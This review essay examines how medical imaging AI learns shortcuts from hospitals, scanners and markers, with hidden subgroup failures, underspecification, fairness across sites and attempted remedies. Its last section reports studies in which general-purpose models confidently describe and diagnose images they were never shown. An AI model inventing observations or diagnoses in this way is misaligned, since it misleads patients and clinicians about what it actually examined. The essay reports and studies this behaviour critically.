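In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse outside the systems that had supplied their training data. A network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. For a network trained at Mount Sinai, the AUC fell from 0.802 there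 to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither network did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

Even the network trained at the NIH reached only 0.750 there, so most of the Mount Sinai network's drop at the NIH comes from films or labels that were hard for both networks, not from unfamiliar images.

The largest fall was that of a network trained on both hospitals, which had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two combined and 0.815 in Indiana. Here the 0.931 is the misleading figure, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 films, and 30% of the patients are ill at hospital A but only 1% at hospital B. A model ignores the lungs and gives every film from A a high score and every film from B a low one. With 310 ill patients and 1,690 healthy ones, there are 523,900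 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The model ranks a pair correctly if the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, which happens in 300 × 990 = 297,000 pairs. It ranks 10 × 700 = 7,000 pairs the wrong way round. In the other 219,900 pairs both patients come from the same hospital, so their scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The pooled AUC is therefore

(297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900 ≈ 0.78

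Within either hospital, every pair is tied, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. The model is therefore useless to any doctor at A or B, even though it looks moderately good on the pooled films.

Zech and colleagues did this calculation on their own data, in which 34.2% of Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of NIH films showed pneumonia. Ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. That is higher than 0.78 mainly because the NIH supplied 72% of the test films, so a smaller share of the healthy patients came from Mount Sinai.

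The jointly trained network did use information from the lungs, but much of its apparent skill came from the same source. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one hospital. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia in each test set, it cleared 70.6% of healthy films in the pooled set, but 45.1% at Mount Sinai and 23.4% at the NIH. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, if anything better than within either training hospital. This third comparison is therefore better evidence that the internal test overstated the network's performance than that the network failed in Indiana.

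Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also separate portable films taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the films by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even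 a model built for one hospital can predict pneumonia partly from the department where a film was taken.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column of the table gives the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated as in the example above.

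| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network's internal results improved and its results in Indiana tended to get worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals about 0.18 wide, but the internal gains are far too large to be due to chance. Labelling could also have caused problems in the original comparisons, since Mount Sinai's software counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. But every row of the table used the same labelling rules, so labelling cannot easily explain the pattern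 there.

### Matching the patients

Another kind of experiment keeps the network fixed and changes the test patients. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a fracture detector on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. They then paired the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with X-rays that did not, and chose the fracture-free X-rays to resemble the fracture X-rays more and more closely.

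The model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.77 when the healthy films were chosen at random. Matching the films with and without fractures on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76, and matching also on body mass index, pain and recent falls reduced it to 0.67. After further matching on facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than chance. Those procedural facts alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

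Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. This suggests that networks can detect hip fractures from the image itself. The Mount Sinai network was crude. It received the whole film shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, and the researchers trained only a final step that used ten summary numbers per film. The Adelaide system first located the hip joint and then examined that region at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and it learned from more carefully checked labels. The Adelaide test was also easier, because fewer variables were available for matching and they had weaker links with fracture. Still, the comparison favours the engineering-gap view, at least for hip fractures. A network that gets little information about the bone will use whatever else predicts the label, and better design may prevent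 this.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system can benefit from using such information. But a radiologist who combines the model's score with the patient's notes may count a recent fall twice, because the score may already reflect it. In their simulation, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The argument for autonomous systems assumes, however, that the hospital will keep sending the same sorts of patients to the same machines.

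### Editing the film

Editing an image can test anything the experimenter can see, while matching is limited to variables that someone recorded. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many teams published in the first months of the pandemic. Their 408 positive films came from a collection of journal figures and web pages, and their 112,120 negative films all came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the label. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on Spanish films.

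The researchers tested two other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, lost as much. The researchers also checked whether the loss arose because the journal figures showed obvious disease while the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests but clear lungs. Counting only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the loss.

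They then edited the films. Radiographers mark X-rays to show which side is left or right, and the style of these markers differed between the two collections. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative film raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative film and lowered them for the positive one, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the film also raised the odds, because patients had been positioned differently in the two collections and the detector had learned to use that difference. These edits are the most direct evidence that a network uses a particular shortcut, since they left the patient's lungs unchanged.

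Poor data collection is a likely cause of shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* reports networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These networks can only rule out the shortcuts they were built to detect. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on positive and negative films from a single Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts, but these too did well on internal test data and badly on external data. The positive and negative films still came from different repositories and periods.

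A shortcut can also work at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, on films from an outside hospital as well as from the training hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector that uses sex will pass an external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their detector's performance came from real signs of disease. This goes somewhat beyond their measurements, which showed that such shortcuts were available at both sites but not how much of the remaining performance depended on them.

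The marker swap shows that a network trained in this way can depend on a marker, but it does not measure how many patients such detectors harmed. Estimating harm would also require knowing which products depend on which cues, how often the association between cue and disease fails in practice, and whether clinicians catch the errors. Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals installed at least one of the faulty models, possibly only for research. DeGrave told the outlet that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

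Editing films by hand is slow and works best for objects with clear edges, but software can now make the changes. *RoentMod* presents a model that synthetically alters chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts in the networks that interpret them. It distinguishes this approach from heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. A heatmap that highlights the lungs cannot show whether the network responded to the disease or to the sharpness of the picture there. Synthetic editing has its own weakness, since an editing model trained on hospital films might add a drain or change the contrast whenever it adds a disease, so that the experimenter changes two things at once.

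### Diet, race and what a network can read

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoids beer or refried beans, which should not be possible. They used a US collection of knee X-rays, more than 25,000 of them according to Medical Economics. ZME Science reports an accuracy of 73% for beer and 63% for beans.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a critical review, mentions the bean result right after warning that networks can find chance associations even in random numbers. Hill and colleagues deny that their result is "mere chance", but also deny that the networks found "a hidden truth about beans or beer" (quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). A plausible explanation is that the X-rays show other patient characteristics associated with diet. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm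 could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. In related work on predicting patients' outcomes, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and outcomes differed greatly between clinical centres, so a model could also take a shortcut by recognising the centre.

The bean detector is a warning about more believable claims. A network that predicts from knee films who will need surgery might reach the same accuracy using the same indirect clues, and the problem would be harder to notice because the prediction is plausible. This also limits Buckner's point about invisible features. Networks may well detect real signs of disease that people cannot see, but accuracy above chance on held-out films does not establish that they have.

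Race raises the same problem with more at stake. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) reported that AI can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group, the training labels will show less of it there, and a network that can recognise the group could fit those labels better by underdiagnosing it too. Developers can crop out a printed marker, but to remove race they would first have to work out which image features reveal it. Testing at other hospitals might not expose the problem if they underdiagnose the same group.

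Evidence that a network can read race from an image doesn't show that diagnostic networks use race, though critics sometimes infer one from the other. In the hip-fracture experiment, Badgeley and colleagues could predict all 19 of the patient and hospital variables they tried from the films, including age and sex, but matching on age and sex barely changed the fracture detector's AUC. Matching on symptoms and hospital procedures lowered it much more. Specialists also confuse the two claims. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents tools for detecting shortcuts, lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" among the documented cases, but the perfect score in Badgeley and colleagues' results is for recognising the scanner from the film.

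Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that if such a model's internal description of an image includes the scanner or the patient's race, every diagnostic tool built on it receives that information. Each tool still has to be tested to see whether it uses the information, for example by matching patients or comparing error rates between groups.

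### Hidden subgroups

The Adelaide fracture detector passed the matching test, but it missed some kinds of fracture more often than others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist sort the fractures by location and appearance. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those whose location was labelled cervical and 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the last figure depends on about four misses, though the researchers found the difference statistically significant. Hidden subgroups like these, on which a model does much worse than its average, can exist even when the hospital stays the same.

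Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and the lung collapses. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The team examined a network trained on the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest films, which had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

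The patients with drains have already been diagnosed and are being treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most need a correct reading because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. This was not visible in the average because the treated patients were the majority. It might not be visible in a test at another hospital either, since hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. In an emergency department, where patients arrive before treatment, the same network could do much worse than its published figure, even with the same scanner and the same disease.

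A network can also score poorly on a subgroup because the labels are wrong, not because it relies on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of limbs and joints. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for films with metal hardware and 0.76 for worn joints. But the people who originally labelled the collection had called only 60% of the worn joints abnormal, so some of the network's apparent errors are cases in which it disagreed with a wrong label. The researchers add that missing joint wear rarely matters clinically. *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya, 2020) cites a worse example of label error. In a review of NIH films labelled with emphysema, a lung disease, 86% of the cases reviewed actually had air trapped under the skin, because the labelling software had not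 distinguished the two uses of the word "emphysema".

Finding a hidden subgroup takes luck or a great deal of work. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they do not think of. They can also read through the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may not notice a rare pattern. Software can group similar images and look for groups with many errors. On the pneumothorax films, this produced a group with a high error rate, where 17% of cases had drains, and a group with a low error rate, where 84% did, but it found nothing useful on the limb films.

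Recent work concentrates on differences that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding subgroups without the information that would define them, and notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories developers have available. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that grouping images by a network's internal features can miss some failures. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so differences in the image signal that affect accuracy may leave little trace in those features. The paper looks for them in the image's spectrum instead. Purkayastha and colleagues say that researchers seldom audit a model's errors, and that most failures come to light through personal experience or social media posts. Hidden subgroups may therefore be more or less common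 than the known cases suggest.

### Same training, different models

All of these experiments look for a fault in one trained network. Underspecification, in which models with equal test scores perform differently after a shift in the data, is a property of the training procedure. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) introduces the idea with the example of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but in the standard model the share of people infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and below 5% with the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on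 the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting program started.

Neural networks also start from arbitrary values, which are determined by a number called the random seed. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on everyday photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

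The researchers ran the same test on a network designed to detect diabetic eye disease in real clinics. Ten copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample (287 photographs against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so testing on the familiar cameras would not have shown a clinic which of the two to buy.

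The evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies photographs of skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Random variation in small samples could explain this for three of the four types tested. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, but if there were no real effect, four independent tests would produce at least one result that low about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory.

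Underspecification gives some support to both views of why models fail. If some copies handle a new camera and others do not, the architecture does not force the failure, and a developer could in principle select a good copy. But selecting it requires photographs from the new camera or other outside knowledge, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem. Scale reduces the problem but does not remove it. A larger network first trained on 300 million images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, and its copies varied less than the smaller network's, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. That was still about nine times the variation on ordinary photographs.

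A software update may involve retraining the model. The new version can match the old one on the manufacturer's test set and still behave differently on a hospital's own camera, so a successful local test of one version is weak evidence about the next.

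## Experiments with remedies: broader data, new training methods and larger models

A developer whose network relies on the wrong features can change its training data, its training method or its size. Researchers often judge such a remedy by how much it narrows the gap between the model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar images. That gap also narrows when a model gets worse on familiar images, so both scores matter.

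### More varied training images

*The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test that separated the variety of training data from its quantity. The researchers had 3,117 brain scans from research projects and memory clinics. One neuroradiologist had rated every scan from 0 to 4 for shrinkage around the hippocampus, a sign doctors use to diagnose dementia, and the researchers trained a network to predict the ratings. Each training set contained 1,568 scans. To add a clinic, they replaced scans from the main research project with equally rated scans from the clinic, so the mix of ratings stayed the same.

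Agreement with the neuroradiologist was measured by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two radiologists typically reach between 0.6 and 0.8. A network trained only on the main project, which had strictly standardised its scanners, reached 0.70 on new scans from that project and 0.72 on a second research project with a similar protocol. At two memory clinics that had supplied no training data, it reached 0.67 and 0.34, so testing only at the first clinic would not have revealed the poor agreement at the second.

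The number of data sources mattered less than how different their images looked. Adding scans from the second research project left agreement at the worse clinic at 0.33, while adding 318 scans from a Swedish memory clinic, where scanner settings varied, raised it to 0.51. Training on scans from the second project, the Swedish clinic and several other European clinics together raised it to 0.58. That closed two-thirds of the gap with the main project, where agreement was still 0.70.

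Training on more varied data did not remove the network's dependence on the scanner. The clinic that started at 0.67 ended at 0.64. Mårtensson and colleagues also had scans of twelve people from an earlier study, each scanned twice in each of three machines on a single day. For some of these people, the ratings from one machine differed noticeably from the rest, and many people's ratings varied more with the broadly trained network than with the one trained on the main project alone. Broad training mainly corrected a tendency to rate shrinkage too low.

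A developer may not need to retrain a whole system for each new machine. Mårtensson and colleagues describe a system for retinal scans, built by De Fauw and colleagues in 2018, that did poorly on scans from a new device. The first part of the system divided each scan into types of tissue, and the second part based its advice on the resulting map. Retraining only the first part, on a much smaller set of scans from the new device, was enough to fix the problem.

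### Thresholds and colours

Pooling data did not help in a more recent experiment. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five standard networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on each of three public collections of retinal photographs. The average AUC was 0.913 on new photographs from the same collection and 0.702 on the other two collections. Networks trained on two collections together had an AUC of 0.695 on the third. The change had a 95% confidence interval of −0.036 to 0.023, which rules out a large benefit.

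Differences in labelling may explain why more varied training images helped with the brain scans but not with glaucoma. One neuroradiologist had rated all the brain scans, whereas each glaucoma collection came with its own labels. More varied images do not reduce λ, the term in the Ben-David bound that grows when hospitals label cases differently. Rahman and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which they did not test. The two pooled glaucoma collections may differ from each other as much as they do from the third, so a network learns separate cues for each.

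They also tried several remedies that leave the training collection unchanged. The table gives averages on unfamiliar collections. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

| Remedy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.506 | 0.616 |
| Training on two collections | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.467 | 0.612 |
| New threshold from 10% of the new images | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.670 | 0.639 |
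| Colour matching | 0.755 | 0.653 | 0.674 | 0.664 |
| Stronger random colour changes in training | 0.754 | 0.607 | 0.729 | 0.668 |

Setting a new threshold took only 48 to 70 labelled photographs from the new collection. It helped most where the old threshold was badly wrong. For one pair of collections, the networks had called 81% of healthy eyes diseased, and the new threshold cut this to 40%, though sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.61. The average gain in balanced accuracy was small, and its confidence interval includes zero. Adjusting the scores had worked for Roschewitz and colleagues' mammography model, but these networks were poor at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones, which a new threshold cannot change. Rahman and colleagues calculate that if 3.5% of the people screened had glaucoma, only about 6% of positive results would be correct even with the new threshold.

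Colour matching gives every photograph the same overall colour statistics. For each colour channel, the software replaces a pixel's value x with

(x − image mean) / image spread × reference spread + reference mean

The reference values are averages over the training photographs, so the method needs no data from the new hospital. The other colour remedy randomly varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue during training, which makes colour a less dependable cue. Each method recovered about a quarter of the lost AUC. A simpler correction, which only balanced the three colour channels, recovered none. Colour differences therefore account for part of the failure, but most of it has other causes.

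The original drop of 0.211 is probably too large. The collections contained only 485 to 705 photographs each and did not identify patients, so one eye of a patient could be in the training set and the other in the test set. Networks trained and tested on one of the collections scored a nearly perfect 0.998. Without that collection, the drop is 0.133.

The networks did no better than chance on a fourth collection, and no remedy helped. Even networks trained on that collection reached only 0.52 on its own test images, so either its labels depend on something the optic disc does not show, or the way the researchers cropped the photographs removed the useful information. Without that second result, a tester could easily mistake the problem for distribution shift.

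### Noise and synthetic images

Mai and Hall tried an easier way to vary the images used to train their COVID-19 model. They added four kinds of random noise to the films, such as the speckle and stray black or white pixels that scanning and transmission can cause. The model's AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.879 on films from other countries, but fell from 0.886 to 0.858 on films from the Spanish network that had supplied the training data.

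The abstract reports that the gap narrowed on all five measures, but it grew from 0.046 to 0.112 for specificity and hardly changed for the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. The AUC gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.021 but also reversed, with the model now doing better on unfamiliar films than on familiar ones. The rise in AUC on unfamiliar films, rather than the smaller gap, is the better evidence that noise helped. Noise also made AUC vary more with the random seed. On familiar films, its standard deviation across 31 runs rose from 0.010 to 0.042.

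Adding noise helped less when the training data contained a stronger shortcut. In further runs, the COVID-19 films and the other pneumonia films came from unrelated hospital networks, so anything that identified the network also predicted the diagnosis. Noise still improved the results, but a large gap remained. Mai and Hall conclude that in such cases, the composition of a small dataset matters more than this kind of alteration.

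Developers can also create new training images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network generates images, another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training the two against each other improves both. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that adding GAN images to the training data raised one model's AUC at outside institutions from 0.836 to 0.933, a large gain, though from a single model.

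A generator can only work from the images and descriptions its developers give it, so it has no basis for drawing a disease that is missing from them. It may be able to show a common disease with the contrast of a different scanner, which would help when the scanner changes. It can also reproduce features that diagnostic models use as shortcuts, such as the drains that accompany collapsed lungs.

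### Training for features that hold across hospitals

Ordinary training lowers the average error over all the training images. Suppose one model has error rates of 5%, 5% and 20% at three equally large hospitals, and another has 11% at each. Ordinary training favours the first model, whose average is 10%. GroupDRO favours the second because it minimises the error of the worst group, which here is a hospital. V-REx adds a penalty for differences in error between hospitals, and it also favours the second model if the penalty is large enough. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features for which the same prediction rule is best at every hospital.

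All three methods use differences among the training hospitals to find unreliable features. They therefore cannot detect a shortcut that works equally well at all of those hospitals, as a portable machine's marker might.

Ordinary training has been hard to outperform. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark DomainBed as evidence that ordinary training performs well when researchers compare methods under one controlled protocol. It also cites theoretical work on conditions in which the search for stable features fails.

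Some later methods give developers more control over which features a network uses. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests one on microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals. A second network estimates which regions of each image matter for the diagnosis, and the training program adds strong noise to the rest to stop the classifier from relying on the background.

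Pei and colleagues trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from the other two. GroupDRO, starting from an ordinarily trained network, was right on 85.6% of images from the fourth hospital and 76.1% from the fifth. With the targeted noise, the figures were 82.1% and 81.9%. The gap shrank from 9.5 points to 0.2, but more than a third of that change came from lower accuracy at the fourth hospital. Pei and colleagues call that hospital "in-domain", although it supplied no training images. The best earlier method reached 80.4% at the fifth hospital, and the gain of 1.5 points over it is smaller than the variation between training runs. The experiment suggests that accuracy at a new hospital can improve, but it gives little reason to prefer the targeted noise over earlier methods.

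Another approach is to identify an unwanted influence and train the network to ignore it. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* applies this to the detection of Alzheimer's disease in routine hospital scans. Age is an obvious problem because people with Alzheimer's tend to be older than people without it. On the full set of patients, the corrected network was right 90.2% of the time and an uncorrected one 85.8%. Among patients matched for age, accuracy fell by 11 points to 79.2% for the corrected network and by 17 points to 68.4% for the uncorrected one. The corrected network's 90.2% covers only the 29.4% of scans for which it gave an answer, because the system withheld predictions it classed as unreliable.

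Zhu and colleagues use a simple example to show why a model should correct for age rather than just remove it. Suppose a brain measurement equals a disease effect of +1 or −1, plus an age effect of +1 or −1, plus a little random variation. At the training clinic, 90% of patients have matching signs for disease and age, so a rule that uses only age is wrong 10% of the time. At another clinic, where the pattern is reversed, the same rule is wrong 90% of the time. A rule that subtracts the age effect from the measurement, which requires the patient's age, is wrong about 2.3% of the time at both clinics.

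That rule also depends on knowing how age affects the measurement. Zhu and colleagues' method is meant to estimate the correction from at least three groups of patients recruited in different ways. In a simulation that supplied the true underlying variables, it raised the AUC from 0.043 to 0.883 when the link between background and disease reversed. On patient records rather than images, it predicted deaths in intensive care across two American databases with an AUC about 0.035 higher than ordinary training.

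### Equal error rates at one hospital

A model can keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital but become much less fair to some of the patients there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The networks covered four tasks: recognising an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or a film with no findings. For each task, the researchers considered age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They used six training methods, with twelve settings and three random seeds for each.

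In this study, the fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model tells ill patients that nothing is wrong, the most harmful mistake in screening. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well a patient's age, sex or race could be predicted from each network's internal description of a film, by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on that description. Networks whose descriptions allowed better predictions tended to have larger fairness gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task. This goes further than showing that a network can recognise race, because it links demographic information to unequal errors, but the correlation does not show that the information causes them.

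Several corrections worked well in Boston. Resampling trains the network on more films from under-represented groups. GroupDRO, applied to patient groups instead of hospitals, concentrates training on the group with the highest error. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal description, and penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with little loss of AUC.

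In Yang and colleagues' "no finding" task, networks with smaller differences in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration. Equal error rates can make a positive result less reliable in one group than in another. Suppose 30% of older patients and 5% of younger patients have a disease, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. A positive result is then correct for 77% of the older patients who receive one and 30% of the younger.

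The networks that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be most accurate at other hospitals, but fairness carried over less reliably. The researchers compared fairness gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with age as the characteristic, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairer networks in Boston were generally the fairer ones elsewhere. But in five combinations the correlation was negative, which means that networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5. A hospital that chose the fairest network on the developer's data could therefore end up with one of the less fair ones for its own patients.

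A change of hospital can affect one group more than another. For example, a network trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and women there at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of about 3 points. Correcting the network at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to correct.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a network. On average over 42 test settings, choosing the network that revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN did best. The paper reports extremely small p-values for these comparisons, one of them below 10⁻⁹³. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a value below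 about 10⁻²⁴, so the tests probably compared computer-generated resamples of the data, and the p-values overstate the certainty of the finding. The evidence on race is also weak, because only one of the outside collections recorded it.

Removing information about patients from a model is not always right. Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer, and Yang and colleagues say a model should use it to the extent that it is a real cause. Their results support testing models locally on each patient group over relying on a correction that a developer makes once and applies everywhere.

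### Pretraining and medical foundation models

Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers often start with a network already trained on other images. The glaucoma networks and Mai and Hall's COVID-19 model were all pretrained on everyday photographs, and all still lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pretraining helped less with medical images than people had expected.

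Self-supervised pretraining trains a network on medical images without diagnoses. The network may learn to fill in a hidden part of an image, or to match two altered copies of the same image. Developers can then train it for each task with a small labelled set. A foundation model for chest X-rays can therefore learn from the films of many hospitals, including those that cannot afford to label them. In principle, this should help most with differences in appearance. For example, a network trained to match copies of a film that differ in contrast should rely less on contrast.

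Self-supervised pretraining does not identify which differences between films are medical. When Yang and colleagues used a self-supervised chest X-ray model to compare their collections, its internal representations showed statistically significant differences from one collection to another. With so many films, even a trivial difference would be significant, and some of the variation may reflect real differences between patients. But any diagnostic tool built on this model would inherit those differences. Pretraining reduces the number of labels a developer needs from a new hospital, but the developer still needs some.

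### General-purpose models

Some current models learn from text and images of every kind, and people use them for medicine without training them specially for it. The newest ones are good at diagnosis in general. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in 2026, reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, compared with 73.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 2025. The best result was 29.4% on a stricter score that also requires the model to take every necessary clinical action and ask every necessary question. These scores do not measure image reading separately, so they cannot show whether it has improved as quickly.

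High scores on image benchmarks can also mislead, because a model may not need the image to answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the additional instructions that testers commonly use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, tissue slide or skin photograph, 200 times for each type. It named a disease more often than it answered "normal", and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

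The same models did well on benchmarks without the images. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range. Chance alone could produce similar figures on yes-or-no questions, where a model that is usually 70% accurate would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing. Asadi and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model can score well without images. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned a shortcut from the text, using patterns in how the benchmark's makers wrote questions and answers.

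A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as indirect evidence of whether the model used it, since nobody can tell from an answer alone what it was based on. A model might give the same answer both times because the image confirmed what the question had already suggested.

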